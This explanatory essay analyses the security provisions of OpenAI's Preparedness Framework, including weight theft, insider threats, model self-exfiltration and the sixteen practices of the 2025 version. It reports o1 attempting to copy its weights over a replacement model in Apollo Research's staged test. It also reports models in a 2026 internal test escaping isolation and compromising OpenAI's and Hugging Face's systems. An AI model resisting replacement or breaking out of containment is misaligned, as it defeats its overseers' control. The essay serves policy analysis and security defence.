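# Security requirements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

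## Why a safety framework contains security requirements

The Preparedness Framework is the policy under which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its AI models for dangerous capabilities and decides what protections they need. It covers a narrow set of dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. In both versions, OpenAI promises tighter computer security once a model becomes capable enough, along with measures to stop customers from misusing it.

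The Preparedness Framework is a policy about dangerous answers, but it also covers passwords, networks and server rooms because a model is stored as files, which people can copy.

### What a thief gets

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine what it can do. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights from theft. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Somebody who steals the weights pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer that from the weights.

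Theft also removes most of the safeguards OpenAI uses to keep a model from causing harm. Monitoring software reads conversations as they pass through OpenAI's servers, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy running on someone else's. Account bans don't stop a person who can run the model without an account. OpenAI trains refusals into the weights, so a stolen copy keeps them, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. OpenAI more or less accepts this in its own testing. Under version 2 of the framework, its evaluators measure capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and they may need to build a separate variant to do so.

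The developer also cannot take back a leaked copy of a model. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The level of security has to depend on what a model can do without its safeguards. Suppose a model can walk a novice through making a known pathogen but refuses every time a customer asks. It is about as safe for customers to use as a model that knows no biology, but far more dangerous if its files are stolen. A security team that looked only at the product's behaviour would guard the two models equally. OpenAI accepted this reasoning from the start. In 2023 it planned to score each model's risk before and after safeguards, and to use the score before safeguards (the "pre-mitigation" risk) to guide its security efforts. Version 2 has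 no such paired scores, but its thresholds are still based on what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

The argument has limits. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. A thief also needs hardware to run the model. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a lone amateur probably couldn't run a stolen copy at home, but could still rent access from the thief.

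Other secrets, such as a model's architecture, are also worth stealing, but RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and most work with a model doesn't require anyone to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can remember an architecture. But customers expect the model to be available at all hours, so the company can't simply keep the weights offline.

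### An outsider, an insider and the model itself

The obvious threat is theft by outsiders, whose skill varies enormously. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations, and cites 38 distinct ways of attacking. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND says that discussions of commercial companies' security often leave out state operations, and argues that AI developers have to consider them because future models may matter to national security.

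An insider, such as an employee or contractor, already has a password, a company laptop and a reason to be on the network, so measures that keep outsiders out don't help. A developer can reduce the risk by giving few people access to the weights, logging how they use it, and requiring a colleague's approval for anything unusual. An outsider who steals an employee's credentials gets the employee's access, so the two threats overlap in practice.

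The model itself is another possible threat. OpenAI lets its models run code and use tools inside its own research systems, so a model with strong hacking skills is already inside the outer defences. It might copy its own weights elsewhere, which is called self-exfiltration (exfiltration is any unauthorised copying of weights or secrets out of the developer's systems). In 2023 OpenAI made the ability to do this "under current prevailing security" one of the criteria for its highest risk level. This threshold is peculiar because a model could fall below it if OpenAI improved its defences, even if the model didn't change. One sample test in the 2023 text concerned whether a model could penetrate any important layer of defence around its weights. Another concerned whether it could persuade an employee to copy them, which would combine the threats from the model and from insiders.

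A model can also do damage without copying itself. In version 2, OpenAI warned that a model able to get past its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) or its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Something close to this happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity test, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

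Defence against a running model restricts the model itself, and is usually called containment. The model gets no internet connection, few credentials and a sealed virtual machine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in the month after the incident, describes security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". RAND's study covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so a good result on its scale would not show whether a company can contain its own models. OpenAI had recognised all these dangers by 2025. Version 2 of the framework said that its approach to the most capable models would need to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, as well as misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions.

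### How the framework sorts models

OpenAI reserves the framework for very large harms. In 2023, it defined "catastrophic risk" as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". In version 2, it counted harm as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The two versions also differ in what OpenAI tracks and how it grades it.

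| | First version, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| What receives a level | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability, with refusals largely absent |

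To become a tracked category in version 2, a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and removed it from the framework. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a watch list called Research Categories, along with the parts of model autonomy that concern long unsupervised action and self-replication. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had no operational role in its work.

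Version 2 defines High capability as capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route, one with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human involvement. The first version, from 2023, used the same labels but drew the boundaries differently, so a model that let an expert develop any novel threat of this kind counted as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company placed a model named Astra at Critical for its cyber capabilities in September 2026.

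For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm ready before deployment, but security controls must be in place during development, because the weights are worth stealing well before any customer sees the model. For a Critical model, both are required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already changed the categories, the levels and the security provisions in version 2, so Axios understates the changes when it describes most of the text as dating back to 2023. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own security section.

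### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reviews the test results and the evidence on safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group, and both versions of the framework state explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

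The board of directors sits above leadership, and under version 2 its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. The power to reverse a decision belongs to "the Board", and OpenAI does not specify whether the committee can use that power alone. OpenAI describes oversight more loosely in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, where the company's determinations about whether protections suffice "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That post covers every stage from training to release, so the looser wording may simply reflect a larger number of smaller decisions.

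Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI therefore writes the requirements, judges whether it has met them and can amend them. This is normal for a voluntary company policy, but it makes the wording important, because an outsider checking whether OpenAI kept a security promise has to start from exactly what it promised.

### Graded tiers and general commitments

One of the two ways a company can word a security requirement is as a graded tier, a named level that states which adversary the defences should withstand and includes a set of measures that somebody can check. RAND's five security levels, which rise with the strength of the attacker, are tiers of this kind. In a hypothetical example, a company might promise "Level B" protection for every model that could help a novice build a weapon. It would specify that Level B should withstand a professional criminal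 gang, and that no employee can copy weights off the cluster without a second person's approval.

A general commitment, such as "We will harden our security as our models become more dangerous," states an aim and lets the company decide what it requires. It is a real promise, and a conscientious company might do more under it than a careless one does under a tier. But an auditor with full access to the company's systems and a copy of its policy could test the two-person rule by trying to copy a file alone, whereas they would have to ask the company what "harden" means before they could test whether it had done so.

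In a security requirement, the stated adversary matters as much as the checkable measures. Encryption and access logs are easy to verify, but they may stop a burglar and fail against an intelligence service, so a list of measures doesn't show whether the protection is sufficient. If a company says only that it can withstand criminal gangs, nobody can see why it believes so. Real policies often fall somewhere between, naming a level without an adversary or setting one precise rule among several loose aims. OpenAI writes its capability thresholds more exactly. The High threshold in biology specifies who gets help and what kind of threat they could then create. A security tier written the same way would specify the attacker and the measures against them.

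RAND argues for precise wording with documents like the Preparedness Framework in mind, and cites the 2023 version. It argues that such policies work only if people outside the company share an understanding of how its measures "translate into actual security", because one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far beyond the company. Precise wording helps outsiders judge a company's defences, but it doesn't guarantee good ones, and a company with vague wording may have excellent defences.

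A company still has decent reasons to keep its security requirements general. RAND acknowledges that developers have much information about their threats and systems that they cannot responsibly share. A detailed public account of defences helps attackers. A fixed list of measures also becomes outdated as attack methods change, and staff may follow the list and lose sight of the threat. These objections seem stronger against publishing detailed measures than against naming an adversary. If a company says its weights should be safe from criminal gangs but makes no such claim about foreign intelligence services, it tells those services little they couldn't guess.

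## The 2023 framework: hardened security at High risk

The security promise in the 2023 framework takes up about half a page, under the heading "Asset Protection". It is one of three "safety baselines"; the other two limit which models OpenAI may deploy and which it may continue developing. OpenAI promises that if a model's risk before safeguards are applied reaches High, or looks likely to, the company will have hardened its security by then so that nobody can bypass its safeguards by taking the model out of its systems. The section also gives a short definition and three sample measures.

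### What sets it off

A High score in any one of the four categories triggers the security baseline. A model that scored High only in persuasion would trigger it, even if it had little ability in hacking or biology. OpenAI explained that abilities in different fields don't improve at the same rate, so waiting for all of them to rise together would be less safe. The commitment applies to models that score "at least" High, so it also covers Critical.

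The security requirement depends on the model's pre-mitigation score, since a thief could train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore can't avoid the requirement by making the model refuse more often. To get the score, its evaluators test base models with prompts tailored to the task, and versions they have fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place.

The tests can still underestimate a model's risk. OpenAI aimed to test the "worst known case", but a thief may have months to find a worse one. In the system card for o1, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2024) described its results as a lower bound because more prompting or training could bring out behaviour that the tests had missed. If a model scored Medium in the tests but would be High in a thief's hands, the baseline would not require OpenAI to harden its security.

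The baseline also applies when a model is forecast to reach High. OpenAI gave no time horizon or probability, and since people at the company presumably expected some future model to reach High, the condition could apply at almost any moment. The Preparedness team, which also runs the tests, was responsible for forecasting. It was to study how dangerous abilities grow as models get larger, watch for misuse, and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board. The group's chair could then press leadership to speed up security work. OpenAI wanted forecasts because some measures need "adequate lead time", and it gave hardened security as the example. If a company waits for a test to show High before it starts improving security, only its existing defences protect the model while that work is under way.

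### The deadline, the aim and the assessor

The security work was due when a model reached High risk, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI promised to test models during training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled, so the work could come due well before training ended.

The aim is harder to pin down because OpenAI words it in three ways. In the introduction, it promises to tailor security to High and Critical models "to prevent model exfiltration". In the baseline, it promises hardening "designed to prevent" anyone from circumventing its controls through exfiltration. The definition that follows requires only network and compute controls "designed to help prevent" such circumvention.

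If someone stole the weights of a High model, OpenAI would have broken its promise as worded in the introduction, but perhaps not as worded in the definition, because controls that failed may still have been designed to help. The definition's wording is the weakest but also the most honest, since no sensible security team guarantees that a theft won't happen. However, OpenAI doesn't state how much the controls must help, or against whom. In the definition, it also writes of keeping "the captured risk" from being exfiltrated, when it presumably means the model that has the dangerous capability.

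The Security team both puts the controls in place and assesses them. OpenAI also promised independent audits of the scorecard evaluations "and corresponding mitigations", to make sure that it reports its results accurately. These audits seem unlikely to cover security, because reproducing a biology test, for example, doesn't show an auditor who can copy the weights. They could perhaps include it, since another passage of the framework calls hardened security a mitigation.

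### Measures that OpenAI "might" take

The baseline ends with three measures, which OpenAI introduces with the words "This might require". The most concrete is compartmentalisation. OpenAI would immediately restrict access to algorithmic secrets and model weights to a list of named people, with a strict approval process for access requests. An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could check this by comparing the list with the access logs. OpenAI might also run the model only in restricted environments, with technical controls that let it moderate what the model can do. An auditor could check some of that, though a lot depends on what counts as restricted. The third measure is to give information security controls a higher priority, which a manager could do just by reordering a list of priorities.

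"Might" applies to all of these measures, including the "immediately" in the passage on access, so they are only examples. The sentence before them contains the binding commitment, which is that OpenAI will harden security by the time a model reaches High, in order to prevent exfiltration. OpenAI would have met that commitment even if the Security team had chosen none of the listed measures, put in other controls and judged those adequate. An outsider could show a breach only by showing that the company had done nothing or had acted late. OpenAI spent several pages of the framework defining when the duty begins, but only a few lines on what it consists of.

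The 2023 text uses "containment" for measures that reduce the risks of somebody possessing a frontier model, and its examples of mitigations include compartmentalisation. The word now usually means restricting a running model. Apart from the restricted environments, the baseline has little to do with containment in that sense.

### One model, two scores

A model that could help anyone who has passed an introductory biology course make a known pathogen would score High before safeguards. If OpenAI then trained it to refuse, and its evaluators found that the protected model gave meaningful help only to people who are already experts, its post-mitigation score would be Medium. OpenAI could release the model, because the deployment baseline allows release at a post-mitigation score of Medium or lower. The company would still have to harden its security, because the pre-mitigation score would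 remain High.

OpenAI might even lower the score without changing the model, since it suggested that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation. That restriction would not stop someone who stole the model from using it, so the case for hardened security would be even stronger.

Now suppose the model, once connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole synthesis of the pathogen without human involvement. It scores Critical before safeguards, so the development baseline also applies. OpenAI may develop a model further only if its post-mitigation score is High or lower, and OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards in place by the time the model reaches Critical. Work that makes the model safer may continue regardless. OpenAI also said it would need dependable evidence that such a model is aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless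 explicitly told to. If the safeguards lower the score only to High, OpenAI can keep developing the model but can't release it.

| Risk before safeguards | Risk after safeguards | May OpenAI deploy it? | May OpenAI develop it further? | Must OpenAI harden security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Yes | Yes | Only if it forecasts High |
| High | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High | High | No | Yes | Yes |
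| Critical | High | No | Yes, with evidence of alignment | Yes |
| Critical | Critical | No | Only to make it safer | Yes |

The last column is the same for High and Critical. OpenAI did not provide even an illustrative list of security measures specific to Critical models. As written, the framework commits OpenAI to the same security for a model that could produce a pathogen by itself as for one that helps a beginner produce one.

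### Who would want to steal it

OpenAI came closest to grading its security in two hypothetical scenarios on the document's last page. In one, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model is High in persuasion, or about as persuasive as someone who can shift national opinion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI then delays deployment until safeguards lower the score to Medium, and it must prevent exfiltration by "relevant actors", who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The chief executive or a designee approves the plan, the board doesn't overrule it, and the advisory group works with the Preparedness and Security teams to carry it out. Before release, an outside audit confirms the Medium score, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

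In this scenario, OpenAI discovers that the model is High after training has finished, and only then turns to security. The baseline requires the hardening by the time a model reaches High, so OpenAI has missed its own deadline unless its defences were already good enough. The scenario includes no earlier forecast that might have prevented this.

In the other scenario, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique, updates its estimates, and projects that a model still in training will be Critical in cybersecurity within six months. At that level a model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in any software project without human help. The team asks for a fast-track review, and the advisory group and the chief executive agree with its evidence. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are in place to keep the post-mitigation score at High or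 below. It also takes security measures against exfiltration by "all newly relevant actors", whom the framework doesn't name.

In both cases OpenAI first asks who would want this particular model and then defends against those people. This is the reasoning behind a graded tier, and it improves on a fixed checklist in one respect, because the defences change with what the model can do. But OpenAI didn't define any named levels. RAND would later grade attackers by capability, whereas OpenAI's scenarios identify them by what they might want. "Foreign disinformation groups" could be a few contractors or a branch of an intelligence service, and a defence that stops the contractors may not slow down the intelligence service at all.

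In the framework's cybersecurity thresholds, OpenAI gives Russian disinformation groups as an example of low-level attackers, possibly working for a state, who rely on phishing, bought tools and other known methods. Together, the two passages imply something like a standard, that the weights of a High persuasion model should be safe from phishing and off-the-shelf hacking tools, though OpenAI never made that connection itself. The phrase about relevant actors appears only in the scenarios, so the Security team had an example to follow but was not required to name an adversary.

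### A model that gets out by itself

A model reaches Critical, the highest level, in autonomy if it can survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction while covering its own costs, do AI research fully autonomously, or copy itself out despite the security in place at the time. OpenAI included the ability to copy itself out because such a model would be very difficult for people to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. Its reasons for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity are related, because a model at that level could be used to hack OpenAI's own infrastructure, among other systems.

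OpenAI didn't discuss how the self-exfiltration condition interacts with the security baseline. Hardened security is required at High, so if OpenAI complies, it will already be in place when a model is assessed for Critical autonomy. The model would then have to defeat the hardened security to qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have to stop making it more capable until safeguards lowered its score, and the obvious safeguard would be even stronger security.

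OpenAI's sample "weights escape" evaluation, which tests whether a model can break through the defences around its weights, could give some warning that a model is approaching Critical. The model might, for example, exploit its browsing environment or find a vulnerability in the code that runs it. Getting through one layer of defence is much easier than exfiltrating the weights, so a model should start to succeed at this test before it reaches Critical. The sample scorecard shows an invented success rate of 0%, but OpenAI labelled everything in the scorecard as illustrative and did not commit to running the test.

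When OpenAI assessed o1 for autonomy in late 2024, it listed four kinds of test: interview questions for research engineers, software repairs, tasks such as renting a graphics processor, and machine-learning competitions. None tested whether the model could get past the defences around its own weights. The nearest evidence in the o1 system card came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and let it find planted memos about plans to replace it with a new model. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its weights over the new model's. It never did so when Apollo left out the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs. The environment was staged and the weights were fake, so these results are evidence only about whether a model would try to escape. OpenAI's threshold concerns whether it could succeed against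 real security, and the company scored o1 Low on autonomy.

### The scores that OpenAI published

OpenAI gave no High scores in the system cards for o1, o3-mini, deep research (a version of its o3 model that browses the web) or GPT-4.5. It published all four cards in the last months before version 2 replaced the 2023 framework. Two earlier models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had the same scores as o1.

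| Model | Date of system card | Cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

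OpenAI stated that these were the pre-mitigation scores for o1 and o3-mini, and it gave the models with mitigations the same scores to be cautious. It described the Medium ratings for deep research and GPT-4.5 as post-mitigation, whereas the security baseline depends on pre-mitigation scores. The difference probably doesn't matter here. OpenAI (2025) noted that GPT-4.5 did worse than its recent reasoning models on most of the framework's tests, and its comments on deep research imply that the models without mitigations were also below High.

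Some of the ratings in the table were close calls. For o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) had ten specialists question the unprotected model about radiological and nuclear weapons, and they initially rated 8 of 123 conversations High. After further expert reviews, all eight were lowered to Medium or Low. A High score in that category alone would have triggered both the deployment limit and the security baseline. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the same threshold mattered greatly for o1-preview, because OpenAI had made no special commitments for a model rated Medium but could not have released one rated High straight away.

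OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is the most interesting card for the security baseline, because a forecast was enough to trigger the requirement. It states that several biology tests put the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, which would be High risk, and that OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. Read literally, the 2023 framework required OpenAI, after this public forecast, to have hardened its security by the time a model crossed the threshold.

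OpenAI's list of mitigations for deep research has one general line on security, "Further investment in enhanced security, including both information security and technical security". The o3-mini card has the same line and the o1 card has a nearly identical one, but neither card included a forecast like this. The list for GPT-4.5, published two days after the deep research card, has no such line, although OpenAI reported there, as it had for o3-mini and deep research, that it was developing threat models for self-exfiltration. The o1, o3-mini and deep research cards summarise the framework's limits on deployment and development but leave out its security baseline. The cards don't show whether the forecast changed anything, though OpenAI may well have been hardening its systems throughout this period.

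OpenAI published version 2 of the framework seven weeks after the deep research card, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first card it released under the new rules.

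## The 2025 revision: the security standard for High capability

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI replaced its half-page on asset protection with a list of sixteen practices that it requires for models with High capability. The list, in Appendix C.3 ("Security controls"), is the High security standard. OpenAI still relied on the framework in 2026. In May, when it introduced its document for regulators, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In November it was still rating new models High or Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

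### One standard for three kinds of model

The framework's main table lists the protections OpenAI must have for each tracked category and level. At High, all the categories share one security standard, but their other protections differ.

| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes, before external deployment | No |
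| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, for external deployment | Yes, for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Security is the only protection the table requires for such a model. OpenAI explains that High is an early milestone in this category. The company will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants to have made real progress on them at High.

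A simpler argument for requiring security here is that a customer who uses a good research assistant doesn't directly endanger thousands of people, but a rival or a government that steals one can speed up its own AI research without having paid for the training. This argument doesn't cover what the model does inside OpenAI, where it would presumably write a lot of the code. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that internal use of such a model should also trigger safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI partly provides for this in another part of the framework, on long unsupervised action, where it lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in a tracked category, but only as a "potential response".

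Different people would want to steal these models. A terrorist group might want the one that helps novices with pathogens but have no use for the research assistant. The sixteen practices are the same for both models, though OpenAI's security staff may well defend the two differently, since OpenAI writes that it chooses security controls by looking at "the relevant security threat models".

### The sixteen practices

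OpenAI sorts the practices into six groups, starting with threat modelling. A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want and how they could get in. OpenAI's threat models must cover outsiders and insiders, and identify the weak points through which someone could reach or misuse a frontier model. Without a threat model, a security team may spend money protecting the wrong things. The team must also review the threat models regularly, because attack methods change, and use them to decide where controls should go. Internal and external assessors then test whether those controls work in practice and report to leadership.

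Defence in depth means putting several barriers in an attacker's way, so that getting past one isn't enough. OpenAI lists physical security at its data centres, network segmentation, workload isolation and encryption. Segmentation divides a network into parts so that an intruder in one can't move freely into the next, and workload isolation separates programs running on shared computers. Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key, although a model has to be decrypted to run. The other practice in this group is "zero trust", which means that being on the company's network doesn't by itself give anyone access. Users and machines have to prove their identity each time, preferably with a key held in hardware, which is much harder to steal by email than a password.

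The access rules matter most against insiders. Least privilege limits employees to the access their jobs require, and separation of duties prevents one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive task. Both also limit what an outsider gains from a single stolen account. Access to models, especially those with High capability, must be "strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals". The rules on identity and devices are firmer, requiring employees to use multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof, such as a physical key) and work on managed devices (computers the company configures and controls). This protects against stolen passwords and infected home laptops. OpenAI must also log and review access so that investigators can find out who opened what.

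Three practices cover how OpenAI builds and buys its systems:

- **Secure development.** Automated tools scan code for flaws, staff carry out formal security reviews, and testers try to break in (penetration testing). The aim is to find holes before an attacker does.
- **Change management.** Somebody must authorise, document, test and approve every change to systems, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI must also be able to reverse a change. This protects against mistakes, and against an engineer who quietly opens a way in.
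- **Supply chain integrity.** OpenAI must buy hardware and software from reputable sources and keep checking its suppliers and software libraries, since an attacker may find it easier to tamper with a component before it arrives than to break in afterwards.

The standard also covers day-to-day operations. On-call staff must monitor security logs around the clock and respond to incidents, because the longer an intruder goes unnoticed, the more they can copy. OpenAI must patch known vulnerabilities. To find unknown ones, it must run red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, across its corporate, research and product systems, and encourage outside researchers to report flaws through bug bounties. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use OpenAI's own models to test its defences.

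The last group covers oversight. Third-party auditors must regularly validate the controls for compliance with relevant standards and for "robustness against identified threats". OpenAI must periodically share findings, fixes and key metrics internally and summarise them for the public. Management must oversee the programme. These practices make it harder for a company to overestimate its defences, though they don't keep attackers out.

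### What an auditor could check

Some of the sixteen practices contain at least one requirement concrete enough that an auditor with access to OpenAI's systems and records could identify any violation. The others each state a principle, and OpenAI decides how fully to apply it.

| Practice | As written | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and device management | Checkable | Staff use multi-factor authentication and managed devices |
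| Change management | Checkable | More than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure |
| Monitoring and incident response | Checkable | On-call staff work 24 hours a day, seven days a week |
| Secure development lifecycle | Checkable | Code analysis, security reviews and penetration tests take place |
| Adversarial testing and red-teaming | Checkable | Exercises cover corporate, research and product systems |
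| Independent security audits | Checkable | Third-party auditors examine the controls |
| Transparency in security practices | Checkable | A public summary exists |
| Least privilege | Principle | "Strictly limited" has no number attached |
| Layered security architecture | Principle | OpenAI names kinds of barrier but not how strong they must be |
| Zero trust | Principle | OpenAI promises to "embrace" it |
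| Supply chain integrity | Principle | OpenAI decides which sources are reputable |
| Vulnerability management | Principle | Patching has no deadline |
| Comprehensive threat models | Principle | OpenAI decides which attackers to include |
| Continuous review of threat models | Principle | "Regularly" has no interval |
| Monitoring and validation of controls | Principle | The assessments have no pass mark |
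| Governance and oversight | Principle | Management "provides oversight" |

The two kinds are not sharply distinct. An auditor could ask to see a threat model and would learn something if OpenAI couldn't produce one. Several of the checkable practices are also easy to do poorly while still meeting the requirement. One short penetration test a year that excludes the research cluster would arguably satisfy the wording on secure development.

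The public summary is the only practice that someone without access to OpenAI could check completely, by looking for it. But "periodically" sets no date by which a missing summary would count as a breach.

Most of the checkable practices are also fairly ordinary. Any large software company would be expected to have multi-factor authentication, managed laptops and round-the-clock staffing, even if it had no High-capability model. These practices still belong in the standard because attackers often exploit ordinary failures, but they make C.3 look more like a description of a well-run security department than a special regime for dangerous models. Many of them also can't be applied to one model at a time. For example, OpenAI can't sensibly require engineers to use managed laptops for a High model and let them use their own for everything else.

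### What the list leaves out

OpenAI doesn't name an attacker in C.3. The practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone from amateur hackers to foreign intelligence services.

The standard also sets no limit on how many people can access the weights, and the word "weights" doesn't appear in C.3. OpenAI could describe access as strictly limited whether ten people had it or five hundred, and it "may" require additional approvals but doesn't have to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to both gaps and suggests a stronger principle, that even staff should find it really hard to download a model's weights.

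The standard also has no rule on how much data can leave the systems that store the weights. Suppose a model's files take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company capped the outgoing connection at one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, and someone would probably notice. OpenAI's "network segmentation and controls" might include such a cap, but the wording doesn't require one.

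The nearest thing to it is in Appendix C.2, on misaligned models, which lists limits on internet access, credentials and system resources as "potential safeguards". These containment measures could hinder a thief as well as a model. But the main table requires safeguards of this kind only when OpenAI deploys a model with High cyber capability widely inside the company. Even then, OpenAI could rely on other evidence, such as evidence that the model reliably follows instructions.

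OpenAI later wrote much more precise rules. In August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI described network controls designed so that one compromised workload doesn't by itself open a path to the internet. It also required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code. By November OpenAI had tested its research systems by having its strongest models try to break out, and had concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access. An auditor could quickly test a rule like that. Difficulty in writing precise security rules therefore doesn't seem to explain why C.3 is vague, though OpenAI may have learned what to write only from the incident.

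The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a measure of how much security is enough. C.3 pairs no tests with its security practices, though the parts of the appendix on misuse and misalignment do pair safeguards with tests. Red-teamers might measure how much effort it takes to make a model give forbidden help, or how many fake accounts they can open before somebody detects them. OpenAI also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past simpler, weaker versions of the company's security controls. If the model fails, the real controls are probably safe for now. This would be a good test of security, but OpenAI lists it under misalignment.

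### The Safeguards Report

For each safeguard it chooses, OpenAI promises to identify a measure of how well the safeguard works and a threshold it must reach. It describes its method for security controls as "similar", so it may set such a measure for them privately. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which is new in version 2. The Safety Advisory Group reviews this report before recommending whether to deploy a model.

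The report should list the ways severe harm could occur and match each one to the security controls and safeguards that address it. It should also cover how effective the safeguards are, how much risk remains and what the evidence doesn't show. For a High biology model, one entry might describe a criminal group stealing the weights through an employee's account and match this to hardware keys, access reviews and a second approval for copying. Such an entry would pair an adversary with a set of measures, as a graded tier does.

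However, the report is internal. For models beyond the High threshold, OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards it uses, but it may redact or summarise that information to protect safety or intellectual property. Outside testers examine the safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and good testers are available.

OpenAI also writes the report for "the given deployment". A model can be stolen whether or not it is deployed, so a High model that stays inside the company for a year needs the same analysis. The framework covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally, including AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, so those models might get a report too. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards, which is reasonable for security because the same networks and access rules protect many models. But a control that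 was good enough for one model may not be enough for the next, because more people want to steal it.

### Standards that cover something else

OpenAI writes that its practices "align with" four established frameworks, ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP. They do quite different jobs.

- **ISO 27001** is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors certify that a company has a working process for finding its risks, choosing controls and checking them. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and which risks it will accept.
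- **SOC 2** is a report by an independent accountant on a service company's controls, measured against criteria from the American accountancy profession's main body. The more demanding version covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Strictly speaking it is an opinion and not a certificate.
- **NIST SP 800-53** is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal systems. The catalogue certifies nothing by itself.
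- **FedRAMP** is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. It draws its requirements from the NIST catalogue, and has traditionally graded services by how much damage a breach would do to the government.

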